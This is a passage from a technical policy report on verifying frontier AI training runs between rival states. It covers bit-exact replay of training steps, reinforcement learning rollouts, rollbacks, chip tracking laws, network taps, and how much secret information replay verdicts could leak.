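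Judging from PaLM, DeepSeek-V4 and ByteDance, it seems very likely that developers can make pre-training steps exactly repeatable on their own machines. None of these projects tested whether a rival could repeat a segment on a separate cluster. The overhead of making steps repeatable is also uncertain. If it were 5%, it would use up half of Cankaya's 10% limit for the whole verification system and raise the earlier estimate of 4–6% for catching a 1% forgery to 9–11%. But if developers already use repeatable kernels for their own reasons, verification would not add this overhead.

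### Keeping the whole stack repeatable

The strongest objection engineers still raise is that exact reproducibility is hard to maintain. A replay matches the original bit for bit only if every component gives repeatable results, including the training framework, the mathematical libraries, the communication between chips, the compiler, every custom kernel and the data pipeline. Some operations have no repeatable version. Nvidia and other companies keep parts of the software closed, so developers can't fix those parts themselves. Developers also update their software constantly, so someone would have to keep rechecking everything.

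Zhou and colleagues call full determinism across the stack "too costly, if not infeasible" for production, and warn that a single library upgrade can break it. Even the repeatable modes of PyTorch, the most widely used training framework, don't guarantee full determinism. Zhou and colleagues add that identical results are especially hard to maintain at companies with several generations of chips and different drivers.

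One reply is that replay only needs each segment to give the same result when it is rerun with the software that produced it. If a developer upgrades a library halfway through a run, the prover records the old version for the earlier segments and the new one for the later segments. The 1–5% difference that Cankaya found wouldn't affect the check, because the verifier would never compare one version with the other. A copy of the software takes up very little storage compared with a 12-terabyte checkpoint.

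Closed software is also less of a problem than it sounds, because the replay cluster can run the same Nvidia library without anyone knowing how it works. The replay does have to use the same kernels as the original run, so the developer must either record which ones were used or switch off the feature that tries several and keeps the fastest. Switching it off may slow training somewhat.

An upgrade can still introduce a new source of randomness. The developer can check for this beforehand by running a few steps twice and comparing the bits. But a short test might miss a rare fault. The faulty kernel at ByteDance failed only on unusual patterns of tokens, and the run had passed 3,000 steps before anyone noticed. Zhou and colleagues regard kernels whose results depend on timing as bugs, and a developer would want to fix many such bugs anyway.

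Developers have other reasons to want repeatable training. DeepSeek uses it to find hardware faults and investigate sudden jumps in a model's error. It can also prevent reinforcement learning from failing. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) describes a run by the company Fireworks in which small differences between training and generation led the software to discard about 45% of the tokens, and the model's performance collapsed around step 20. A run in which training and generation matched bit for bit discarded no tokens and stayed stable.

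This makes the objection much weaker for declared training runs at a few large developers, which replay is meant to check. It is still a good argument against requiring every program in a data centre to produce identical bits. Many people who write scientific and commercial software have no similar incentive, and rewriting all of their programs would be a huge job.

Repeatable software can't prevent hardware faults. Chips sometimes produce a wrong number without reporting an error, and OpGuard has found more than 21 such cases at ByteDance. In an exact replay, this kind of error would cause a false alarm.

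### Replay on a smaller cluster or different chips

Replay also has to work on machines other than the ones that did the training. The cost estimates assumed a replay cluster with perhaps 1% of the original capacity. If 20,000 chips each computed a share of a sum, 200 chips must compute the same shares in turn and combine them in the original pattern, because dividing the work into 200 larger shares would change the rounding.

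Reproducing a training step exactly on a different number of chips seems possible, since OpGuard can already imitate one way of dividing a model among chips while running it on more or fewer. Some divisions need no imitation. When Cankaya spread the layers of a model over one, two and four chips, the results were identical, because each chip only passed finished numbers to the next. But imitating how a huge cluster divides a model could make replay slower, and nobody has reported by how much.

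Different chip models are a bigger problem, because software can't change the order of additions inside the chips' matrix circuits. Those in Nvidia's A100, for example, add eight products at a time to a running total. Other models use groups of a different size and cut off the extra digits at a different point. Chips also approximate some functions, such as exponentials, differently. Software like Verde's can prescribe an order for all chips, but to get the same bits from every manufacturer's chips, it might have to avoid the matrix circuits, which do most of the computation and are the main reason AI chips are fast.

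The easiest solution is to replay the training on the same model of chip. If China trained on Huawei's Ascend chips, an American verifier would replay the segments on Ascend chips, and a Chinese verifier would use Nvidia chips for an American run. Each side would distrust the other's hardware, but could still use it under Cankaya's proposal, which hides the claimed result from the fast chips. An exact match makes this simpler, because the trusted device only has to compute and compare a hash. The verifier would need to wipe the chips between neighbouring segments, since the starting weights for segment 38 are also the correct answer for segment 37.

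The alternative is emulation, in which software imitates a chip. Cankaya demonstrated this for inference on Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion weights. The program copies the order in which the chip adds numbers, which digits its matrix circuits cut off, and how it approximates special functions. For the exponential function alone, it uses a 4-gigabyte table of the chip's outputs for every possible 32-bit input. It reproduced one of the model's attention blocks, which relate the words in a text to one another, with no differences in 71 million intermediate values. Cankaya matched results from four types of Nvidia chip, the A100, L40, L40S and H100.

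Emulating training would take a lot of computing. Cankaya's estimates imply that a current high-end server processor can sustain about 16 trillion operations a second, and that emulation takes at least ten times as many operations as the original computation. A verifier would need about 2,100 such processors to replay 3% of a run of 10²⁴ operations within 100 days. Training the larger version of DeepSeek-V4 took about 10²⁵ operations, by the usual rule of six per active weight and token, so replaying the same share in the same time would take about 21,000 processors. That is a lot, but not an absurd number for a state. However, the factor of ten is a minimum, and Cankaya's program doesn't cover the backward pass or the exchange of gradients between chips.

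Cankaya expects emulation to work for other manufacturers' chips, because researchers have measured the matrix circuits of some AMD chips in the same way as Nvidia's. But nobody appears to have taken the first step for Huawei's Ascend chips by publishing such measurements, or to have published a bit-for-bit comparison of Ascend and Nvidia chips. DeepSeek tested one of its communication methods on both, but reported only speed results. The finding that two cards of the same model give the same results also comes from Nvidia hardware, so somebody would have to confirm it on Ascend before two governments could rely on matching chips.

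## Reinforcement learning, restarts and changing code

The replay protocol treats a training run as a fixed sequence of steps. Some training is like that. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a replay scheme for companies that pay a cloud provider to adapt a model. The customer supplies the data and chooses the settings, so both sides know what should happen before training starts.

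During a frontier training run, the model writes some of its own training data, chips break down, engineers return to earlier checkpoints when something goes wrong, and the code changes. The objection is that nobody could describe such a run well enough for a rival to repeat it, even if every step is exactly repeatable.

### How reinforcement learning works

In pre-training, a model learns from existing text, while in reinforcement learning it learns from its own attempts. The model receives a task, such as a bug to fix, and produces an attempt, known as a rollout. During the rollout it may use tools, for instance running a program and reading the output before continuing. A scoring program gives the rollout a reward, perhaps 1 if the repaired code passes its tests and 0 if it fails. The training software then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring rollouts more likely.

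DeepSeek trained V4 with a common method called GRPO, in which the model tries each task several times and the software compares the scores within the group. Rollout i gets an advantage of

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

where r stands for the rewards. In the simplest version, the weights then move in the direction

Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ)

where π(yᵢ) is the probability the model assigns to rollout yᵢ. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If the prover falsely scored a third attempt as a success, these would change to 1.29 and −0.77. A single wrong score therefore changes what the model learns from all eight attempts.

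Developers usually split the work between an inference engine, which produces the rollouts, and a trainer, which updates the weights. The two programs run at the same time so that chips don't stand idle while one waits for the other. As *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, one batch can then contain rollouts from several versions of the model, and a single rollout can begin under one version and end under another.

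### Replaying the update

Once the rollouts exist, the update is an ordinary training step, so a verifier can repeat it from the recorded batch without generating the rollouts again. *Exact-Input Optimizer-Batch Replay*, part of the documentation for a small open-source training tool called retrain, describes one way to do this. The tool saves the batch just before the update, including the tokens, the probabilities the model gave them when it generated them, the advantages and the state of the random-number generators. It can then repeat the update without access to the tasks, the tools or the scoring program.

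In the tool's first live test, two replays of the same update had identical inputs and measured error but produced different final weights. The difference was about 8% of the size of the update. Tolerating a difference that large would let a forger hide sizeable changes, so reinforcement learning needs deterministic kernels as much as pre-training does.

The record has to include the original probabilities because the inference engine and the trainer often disagree about them. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a correction that multiplies each token's contribution by

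k = p / q

where p is the probability according to the trainer and q the probability according to the inference engine, both for the same weights. Since q affects the update, a verifier without q can't reproduce the result. Saving it takes about 4 bytes per token, or 4 terabytes for a trillion tokens, which is a third of one checkpoint for a trillion-weight model.

Asynchronous workers also complicate replay, because the contents of a batch may depend on which rollouts finish first. Hatta points out that the random numbers a run draws depend on how the system schedules its workers as well as on the seeds. DeepSeek's software also decides during training how many smaller batches to divide the work into, which can change the order of additions. The verifier only needs to know which rollouts went into each batch, in what order, and how the software divided each batch, so it doesn't have to recreate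 the workers' timing.

### Checking where the rollouts came from

Replaying the update alone leaves a large gap, because the verifier also needs to know that the declared model wrote the rollouts. A prover could have a stronger, forbidden model write them and declare them as the trained model's own, and every update would still match.

*NovaFabric* (2026), a proposal for keeping evidence of what AI agents have done, distinguishes replay that runs a live model again, which may give a different result, from replay that reconstructs a session with stored responses, which gives the same result every time. For training, a verifier could combine the two by recomputing the model's own outputs while feeding it the stored responses from its tools.

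Running the tools again often wouldn't work. A website may have changed since the training run, and even a closed test environment can produce a new timestamp or a randomly named file. The model reads the new output and writes something slightly different, which changes the rest of the rollout, so retrain warns that matching seeds are not enough when a model uses tools.

| Part of the record | Can the verifier recompute it? |
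|---|---|
| The model's text | Yes, from the weights, the seeds, the tool responses and the conditions that affect rounding |
| Results of programs run inside the data centre | Often, if the prover saved the environment's starting state |
| Responses from outside websites and services | Not reliably |
| Scores from automatic tests | Usually, by running the tests again |
| Scores from a model acting as judge | Yes, by replaying the judge |
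| Scores from people | No |

Developers already keep part of this record. DeepSeek trains its models in hundreds of thousands of sandboxes, isolated environments where they can run programs. It logs every command and result in each sandbox in order, so it can reproduce any past session. The log also lets an interrupted job resume without repeating commands that might behave differently the second time. Fireworks AI's *Notes on DeepSeek-V4* reports that the V4 model itself judges attempts at tasks that are hard to score automatically. Replaying those scores only requires more inference.

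Responses from outside services are the weakest part. The network taps that Cankaya and colleagues propose would hash everything that enters the data centre, so a prover couldn't invent a web page afterwards. But the prover could set up the website itself and have a forbidden model write the pages. The parties might have to limit which outside services a model can use during training, or inspect what those services sent. This would restrict developers who train models on the live internet.

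A prover could also generate honest rollouts and keep only the ones that push the model in a direction the prover wants. The prover should therefore commit to all of them, including those it discards, along with the rule for choosing. DeepSeek found that selection can also happen by accident. If the software restarts interrupted rollouts from scratch, short answers are more likely to finish, and the model learns to write shorter ones. DeepSeek avoids this by saving each token as soon as the model writes it, which also produces the kind of record a verifier would want.

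The trainer may use a rollout in segment 38 that an earlier version of the model wrote during segment 37, which can complicate sampling. The simplest solution is to check each rollout in the segment where the model wrote it. Replaying segment 37 recreates every version of the weights in that segment, so the verifier can test the rollouts they produced without any extra replay. A rollout that spans two segments needs a check in each.

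### Making the two programs agree

An inference engine generates a rollout one token at a time, but a trainer can process a finished rollout in a single pass. If the two compute exactly the same probabilities, bit for bit, the verifier needs only that single pass to check whether each token follows from the declared weights and seed.

Developers want the engine and the trainer to compute the same probabilities because a mismatch can ruin training. The model is supposed to learn from its own attempts, but in effect a slightly different model wrote them. Xin and colleagues found that, with standard software, a trainer recomputing the probabilities in its rollouts exactly matched only 1–48% of them. One cause is that the engine and the trainer divide the text differently, which changes how the chips group their additions. In one of the paper's experiments, training collapsed with standard software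 but stayed stable with matching software. In vLLM's small demonstration of exact agreement, the model also earned lower rewards when the two programs used different kernels.

*Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) presents VeXact, an inference engine that uses the trainer's own model code and adds numbers in a fixed order. It is meant to let researchers compare an ordinary run with one that has no mismatch and see which problems the mismatch causes. LMSYS combined its inference software, SGLang, with a training program called slime to try to make whole reinforcement learning runs reproducible.

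Some developers prefer to accept the mismatch. *QaRL* (April 2026) reports that exact agreement makes the work take about twice as long on average with 2025 software, and corrects for the differences instead. With newer software, Xin and colleagues needed only 3% more time to generate each token, although their largest model had 70 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model.

A better reason to doubt that all developers will adopt exact agreement is that it would not remove every mismatch. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* points out that rollouts from older versions of the model cause a mismatch even when both programs use identical kernels. A developer who uses such rollouts to keep every chip busy needs a training method that tolerates some mismatch, and may see little point in removing the rest.

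Replay could still work in that case, because it only requires each program to give the same result when the verifier runs it again, even if the two programs disagree with each other. The verifier would have to repeat the original generation, using the recorded batch sizes and software versions, instead of taking the shortcut of checking a rollout in one pass.

### Hardware failures

Large training runs often stop. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips, roughly one every three hours. More than three quarters came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults.

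After a failure, the developer loads the last checkpoint and repeats the lost steps. With a checkpoint every 14.4 minutes, as in the earlier example, a failure would waste about seven minutes of training on average, or 4% of the time between failures at Meta's rate. If the steps are exactly repeatable, the second attempt produces the same weights as the first, and the verifier can replay the segment as usual. Replacing a failed chip with one of the same model shouldn't change the weights either. If the run continues on fewer chips, the record has to show how the work was divided among them from then on.

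Restarts could even help, because each one makes the developer repeat some steps. By comparing the hashes of those steps from before and after the failure, the developer can find out early whether its training is as repeatable as it thinks.

### DeepSeek-V4's rollbacks

A rollback is harder to handle than a restart, because the developer returns to an earlier checkpoint and then does something different. DeepSeek had to do this while training V4, because the model's error sometimes jumped suddenly. V4 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains hundreds of small networks (experts) and a router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek traced the jumps, called loss spikes, to extreme values in the expert layers, which the router seemed to make worse. Rolling back helped for a while, but the spikes came back.

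The eventual remedy was a method called Anticipatory Routing. At step t, the model does most of its computation with the current weights, Wₜ, but chooses the experts with older ones:

experts for step t = router(Wₜ₋Δ, batch t)

The software fetches each batch Δ steps early, works out which experts to use, and stores the choices for later. This makes training about 20% slower, so DeepSeek doesn't leave it on. When an automatic detector finds a spike, the system rolls back a short way, switches Anticipatory Routing on, and returns to normal training after a while. Fireworks AI, which sells training infrastructure, calls this "a conditional runtime intervention" rather than a new training objective.

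In this mode, the next weights depend on more than the current checkpoint, the batch and the settings, so a verifier who starts from a checkpoint also needs the stored choices for the next Δ steps. The larger V4 model picks 6 experts in each of 61 layers. At 2 bytes per choice, the choices for a full batch of 94.4 million tokens take up about 70 gigabytes. Ten such batches would add little to a checkpoint of more than 10 terabytes. The verifier can check these choices the same way as old rollouts, by recomputing them in the segment that produced them.

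The abandoned steps matter more. Suppose a spike appears at step 36,400 and the system returns to step 36,000. The run now has two versions of the same 400 steps, and only one leads to the final model. If the prover could write off the other version without evidence, it could also claim that chip-hours spent on a secret project went to abandoned steps. In a run of 10²⁴ operations, writing off 5% would hide 5 × 10²² operations, five times the level at which MIRI's draft treaty begins supervision.

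The prover should therefore commit to each checkpoint when it is saved, including those later abandoned, and the verifier should sample the abandoned ones like any others. Exact replay would normally reproduce a real loss spike, but not one that began with a silent hardware error. In that case, an honest developer would have to explain the mismatch.

| Event | What the prover adds to the record |
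|---|---|
| Hardware failure | The last good checkpoint, the steps repeated, and any new division of work among the chips |
| Rollback | The abandoned steps and their checkpoints, the checkpoint restored, and the rule or decision that triggered the rollback |
| Temporary training mode | The steps at which it began and ended, and any stored data it used, such as expert choices |
| Code change | Both versions, the first step that used the new one, and any program that altered the checkpoint |

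### Changing the code during a run

DeepSeek planned many of V4's changes in advance. Training began with texts of about 4,000 tokens and moved in stages to a million. DeepSeek also increased the batch size and switched the model to a way of relating distant words that takes less computation. A prover can commit to a schedule like this before the run starts.

The prover can't commit at the start of training to a repair that engineers invent halfway through, but it can commit to the new code before running it. This stops it from writing a convenient version after seeing the results. Engineers sometimes also change the model itself between two training steps, for instance by adding a component. The verifier must be able to rerun that change too, or the prover could use it to swap in a different model.

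Commitments alone don't prove that the chips ran the declared code. Baker and colleagues suggest using network taps to log random samples of everything entering the chips, including the kernels. The verifier could then compare those samples with the declared version, but the taps would have to be placed inside the cluster.

### What counts as the run

Even a perfect replay does not prove that the prover declared everything that shaped the model. Scher and Thiergart warn that it may be impossible to know whether a transcript is the only feasible one that produces the observed weights. The agreement therefore has to define what counts as part of a run.

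In DeepSeek's post-training, for example, the company first trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding. It then combined more than ten of these teachers into a single student through distillation, in which one model learns to imitate others. The student's own training could take little computing even if the teachers' training took a great deal. If eleven teachers each took 9 × 10²³ operations, every one would fall below a limit of 10²⁴ per run, but together they would take almost ten times that limit. A declaration of the student should include its teachers and the base model they started from, with the base model counted once.

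The verifier also needs the teachers' outputs to replay the student's training. DeepSeek's system temporarily stores a teacher's final internal state for each token, from which it can rebuild the probabilities of all possible next tokens. For a teacher the size of the larger V4 model, these states would take about 14 kilobytes per token at 2 bytes per number, or 14 terabytes for a billion tokens. The prover could avoid using that space by keeping the teachers' weights and letting the replay cluster recompute the states.

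Experiments usually affect the final model only through what engineers learn from them, so the verifier can replay the main run without them. But they use chips, and undeclared chip-hours would look like a secret project. The prover would therefore have to declare experiments as separate runs, perhaps with simpler records for small ones. An exemption for small experiments would need a limit on their total computing, since a developer could otherwise divide a large project into many small ones.

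When several data centres train one model, the declaration has to cover all of them, even if they are hundreds of kilometres apart. Inspectors could match the hashes of data leaving one site with those of data arriving at another, or sample the links at random if there is too much traffic to record. If a site received weight updates from an undeclared data centre, inspectors could use replay to check that the site had applied them correctly, but not to find out how the other data centre had produced them.

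## Why developers and chipmakers resist recording

A complete record of a frontier training run would contain the weights, the code, the data, the rollouts and every repair that engineers made. Developers already record much of this for their own use. ByteDance fingerprints the operations in its training runs to find bugs, and DeepSeek logs every command its models run in their sandboxes. But developers resist letting outsiders check the record because it contains their secrets. Chipmakers worry that a logging function would make their products less secure and harder to sell. And neither the US nor the Chinese government would trust a record made by the other's chips.

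### Long secrets and short ones

A replay cluster has to release a verdict, and any output could carry information it shouldn't. For example, a rival might hide a message in the timing of the verdict or in small changes to the cluster's power use. Suppose such a hidden channel carried 1,000 bits a second. The sizes this table gives for the code, the method and the settings are only illustrations.

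| Secret | Size | Time to leak |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion tokens of training text | 200 terabytes | 51,000 years |
| A trillion weights, at one byte each | 1 terabyte | 250 years |
| A million lines of code | 40 megabytes | 4 days |
| A two-page description of a training method | 5 kilobytes | 40 seconds |
| The learning rate, batch size and similar settings | 200 bytes | 2 seconds |

The weights are fairly safe because there are too many of them to leak quickly. Slowing the channel to one bit per second would also protect the code, which would take ten years to leak, but the method would still leak in about 11 hours.

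A short secret can be very valuable. DeepSeek's Anticipatory Routing, which stopped its model's training from becoming unstable, uses slightly older weights to choose the experts. DeepSeek published the idea, but a company that had kept it secret would have lost most of its advantage as soon as a rival heard that sentence. A rival with plenty of chips might even prefer the method to the trained model's weights, because it could use the method to train a larger model.

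A rival may learn a developer's method without a description of it. If it already suspects that the developer uses one of 16 known methods, four bits of information are enough to identify which one.

Commitments can also reveal secrets. Nobody can work back from a hash to a large file, but a verifier could hash every plausible learning rate and see which one matches the prover's commitment. The prover can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it.

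### Nvidia's case against built-in controls

The public argument about controls inside AI chips has so far been about location checks and remote shutdown, not training logs. In the summer of 2025, China's cyber regulator called in Nvidia over its H20 chips. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator's claim that American AI experts had "revealed" that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely.

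Nvidia also faced opposite pressure from some American politicians, who wanted chips to have functions like these. The company answered both sides in August with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which it published in English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*.

Nvidia argued mainly that a hidden control is a weakness, no matter who it is meant for. If a government can switch off a chip, a hacker who discovers how can do it too, and Nvidia's chips are also used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar. The company cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with a government backdoor that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. Researchers found flaws that could have let others tamper with it, and the government's access made users trust it less. Nvidia did not object to monitoring software that customers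 choose to use and control themselves.

Much of Nvidia's security argument applies to on-chip logging, even though the company's statement doesn't mention training logs and a logger of the kind Shavit proposed couldn't switch anything off. The logger would have to copy pieces of the model from the chip's memory at moments the owner couldn't predict, and the owner must not be able to disable it. A hacker who took over the logger would be well placed to steal the model. The logger would also fail Nvidia's test for acceptable monitoring, which is that the customer stays in control. The strength of this argument depends on how much new code the logger would need and who could update it, since AI chips already run firmware with wide access to their memory.

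The commercial objection is that customers who can buy a similar chip without a logger will probably do so, so no manufacturer wants to be the first to add one. An agreement that required loggers in every large AI chip would remove this disadvantage, but it would have to cover Huawei as well as Nvidia.

### Location checks become harder to refuse

American lawmakers kept pressing for location checks. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who used to design chips as a physicist, at first had a plan that would also have stopped unlicensed chips from starting up, Reuters reported. The Chip Security Act, which lawmakers introduced in May 2025 and Foster cosponsors, is milder. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says in its defence of it, *The Chip Security Act*, that the text rules out any reading that would require "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

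*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's March 2026 version, which would give the Commerce Department a year to require some reliable way of showing whether a chip exported from the United States had been diverted. That could be software, firmware, hardware or just a periodic audit of the customer's site. Under the strictest option, a chip would signal its location whenever it came online.

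The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers including Nvidia, opposed the bill that month and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it anyway on 26 March. Prosecutors had just charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

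In November, Foster said that Nvidia's representatives had been much less doubtful in private, and had answered the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to requests for confirmation. Foster's account is weak evidence by itself, but Nvidia's actions since then are consistent with it.

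Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits. When Nvidia first described it, the software was optional and could also monitor power use and temperature, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. It now covers more than 100,000 chips, equal to about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI had counted.

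The bill is close to passing. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, and that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. As of 4 December, it had not yet passed this one. Nvidia's chief executive, who testified to Scott's committee on 3 December, conceded in the *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that no company could stop smuggling alone.

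None of this commits anyone to recording training:

| Control | Position in early December 2026 | Use in a training agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | The Chip Security Act would require this or another check on diversion, for exported chips | Helps find hidden data centres |
| Fleet Intelligence | Nvidia will require it for neoclouds outside the US | Power readings could help with compute accounting |
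| Remote shutdown | Nvidia rejects it, and the Act doesn't require it | Could help enforce an agreement |
| On-chip training log | Neither the Act nor Nvidia's programme includes it | Would link a declared run to particular chips |

In only eight months, chip tracking went from "potentially infeasible" to compulsory for some of Nvidia's customers. When chipmakers say on-chip logging is impossible, governments should ask for the technical reasons before believing them.

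Nvidia also has some reason to fear that one control will lead to another. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in the new year that would require an advanced chip to have a valid licence before it could connect, so refusing the licence would stop the chip from working.

### Chips that a rival cannot trust

An American law can require American companies to add a function to their chips, but it can't make China believe what the function reports. The H20 dispute is a small example, in which Nvidia could deny that its chips had a backdoor but had no way to prove to a suspicious government that they didn't.

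Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and others of ways to check a chip's design and manufacture. No single method gives enough assurance against a highly capable state. An attacker could hide a malicious circuit in a component design that the chipmaker licensed from another company, or swap the piece of silicon inside a finished package. Neither change can be patched after the chip is installed, as a software flaw can.

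Nuclear inspectors have faced the same difficulty on a much smaller scale. They may want to confirm that an object is a warhead, but measurements of its radiation can reveal its design. Researchers therefore built "information barriers", which analyse the measurements and release only a yes or no. One, CIVET, does this on simple hardware with software that both sides developed together. Another, TRIS, uses custom hardware to perform one operation on a compressed radiation spectrum.

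After three decades of such work, a review that Cankaya quotes still found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". An Nvidia H100 has 80 billion transistors, and replay needs thousands of such chips to run whatever code the prover declares. Cankaya wants researchers to put much less effort into building processors that rival states could both trust. That seems right for an agreement between the United States and China, though loggers built into chips could still be useful within one country or between allies.

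### Recording outside the chip

Cankaya instead proposes recording the traffic around the chips and letting each side watch the recording equipment. That equipment has to hide the prover's data from the verifier, and both sides need to know that it does.

When data leaves a monitored group of servers, a tap that the verifier trusts computes a hash of the data and sends it down an optical fibre. A splitter in the fibre sends the prover a copy of the signal. The prover recomputes the hash from its own copy of the data and compares the two, so it can tell if the tap has sent anything else. The tap doesn't attach a timestamp, because the last digits could hide a message, so each side records the hash's arrival time itself.

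The light could still carry a message in its wavelength or in the time between hashes. To remove any such message, the prover converts the light into an electrical signal and resends the bits with its own laser, in batches or at random times. The prover's equipment could change the hashes, so a second splitter returns a copy of the forwarded signal to the verifier's device, which confirms that they are unchanged.

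The prover could try a similar trick in the opposite direction and hide forbidden results in ordinary outgoing traffic. Internet packets have header fields that can hold almost any number. Cankaya and colleagues would overwrite these fields with random numbers that neither side controls. In a typical coin-flip protocol, the prover and verifier each commit to a secret number, a and b, then reveal them and use

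r = (a + b) mod N

where N is the number of values the field can hold. As long as one side chose its number at random, r is random too, so neither side can use it to send a message.

This approach needs far less from chipmakers, although they would have to help with taps on copper cables inside their racks. Nvidia's warning about single points of failure applies to part of it. A passive splitter can't interrupt the traffic, but traffic has to pass through a device that rewrites packets, so if that device breaks, the servers behind it lose their connection. Cankaya and colleagues would limit the damage by spreading the job over many devices, perhaps one for every few thousand chips.

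The taps can also expose secrets. They would usually sit just inside the point where the data centre decrypts incoming traffic, so customers' messages would pass unencrypted through a device the verifier relies on. If the data centre also encrypts its internal links, the tap can hash the encrypted data instead. The prover keeps the keys and uses them only if the verifier challenges a record.

Taps at the edge of a data centre show only what goes in and what comes out, whereas Shavit's on-chip logger would show which weights were in a particular chip's memory.

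Memory challenges might close part of this gap without a logger in the chip. A probe outside the server requests randomly chosen pieces of the data the server should be holding, and measures how quickly they arrive. Ordinary server memory responds in about 100 nanoseconds, much faster than any disk, so a server that had replaced the declared data would respond late. But AI servers can also read each other's memory very quickly, and Cankaya knows of no experiment in which a network probe could distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's.

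### Whose computers should do the replay

Hashes protect the prover's secrets until the verifier challenges a record. Then a computer has to read the actual weights, code and data. Cankaya would do this inside the prover's own data centre, so the data never leaves the building, even in encrypted form.

The choice of computer determines who has to worry:

| Replay computers | How the verifier could be deceived | What the prover exposes |
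|---|---|---|
| Trusted by the prover only | They could report a match without doing the work | Only the verdict |
| Trusted by the verifier only | The prover could tamper with them | Weights, code and data, to a machine that may be working for a rival |
| Some trusted by each side, with a verdict only if they agree | The prover could tamper with the verifier's machines | The same secrets, but the prover checks everything that leaves |

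Baker and colleagues would have the verifier supply the chips, while Cankaya prefers the arrangement in the last row, which adds a third set of computers from another party. A verdict would leave the room only if all three sets agreed, and both sides would see it at the same time.

A dishonest prover then can't use its own machines to fake a pass, and a dishonest verifier can't use its own to invent a violation, because the results from both sides' machines have to match. The scheme depends on different computers getting identical results, which is another reason to want training that repeats bit for bit. The machines also must not share a flaw, so the parties would have to build them from different parts and with different software.

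The verifier's machines are still the prover's biggest risk. Once those machines have read a frontier model, the prover can hardly let the verifier take them home, so the verifier might never be able to take apart the machine that did the replay and check it for tampering. Instead, the verifier could bring several identical machines and dismantle one, chosen at random, before any of them handled secret data. Cankaya suggests something similar for the optical parts, which either side could remove and send to a laboratory at short notice.

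The verifier could reduce this exposure by using the prover's own fast chips and hiding the claimed result from them. A simple device would then compare the results. It would still have to read the prover's files to check them against the commitments, but it would be much easier to inspect than an AI chip and would have fewer places to hide anything.

However, the prover might have loaded the answers into its chips or their storage beforehand. A run faked by joining two different models could have just one false segment, so a single hidden checkpoint of 12 terabytes might be enough to fake the right answer. The verifier would need to wipe the equipment first. Cankaya describes filling all of the equipment's memory with random data and then asking for random pieces of it, to show that no room is left for anything else. This would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a few hundred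 chips, and hours for their drives.

Nobody has settled how many replay rooms there should be. A room in every data centre would keep secrets where they already are, but each extra room is another place where a guard could make a mistake or an inspector could smuggle something out. A few shared rooms would be easier to guard, but developers would have to send their most valuable files there.

### How much a verdict can leak

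Even if the verifier's machine is perfectly isolated, it can send the verifier a message by reporting a false result. When its result disagrees with those of the other machines, the check produces no verdict, which the verifier can see. Cankaya counts each such fault as a one-bit leak and proposes an agreed limit on faults, beyond which the parties would investigate.

The leak is a little larger than that, because the machine can also choose which checks to spoil. If it can spoil up to m of n checks without arousing suspicion, it can send

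log₂ [C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,m)] bits

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i checks out of n. With 299 checks and at most three faults, that comes to about 22 bits. At this rate, a rival would need more than 300 billion training runs to steal a trillion weights, and even the two-page description of a method would take about 1,800 runs.

But 22 bits are enough to answer 22 yes-or-no questions. The verifier could program its machine in advance to look for particular methods or data sources and report which ones it had found. The prover could reduce the leak to a single bit by insisting on one verdict for all 299 checks. If any check failed, the verifier would then need more access to find out which one. The parties' choice between 22 bits and one would probably depend on how often an honest prover failed a check.

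The secrets objection is therefore much weaker for model weights than for training methods. A well-built room could make it practically impossible to steal a model through the verdicts, but it could not guarantee that a rival would learn nothing about how the developer trained the model. *AI 2040* avoids much of this problem by having frontier developers publish their training methods, though that would also help their competitors catch up.

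### What developers support and what they install

Developers now speak more favourably of verification in public. Leading figures from all the major companies joined the July 2026 request for pacing tools, and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has proposed common limits on training.

None of this is a promise to install anything. The July request was for government support for tools, and pacing doesn't necessarily require replay. An auditor could check a cap on research computing without it, so a developer could sincerely support the cap and still refuse the replay room.

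No frontier developer appears to have publicly agreed to put a foreign verifier's taps in its data centres or let a rival's machines replay its training. amodo's pilot covers only inference on a single rack of chips. Nvidia has gone further than the developers in one respect, by making some customers run its monitoring software, but the software reports to an American audit and doesn't record what the chips compute.

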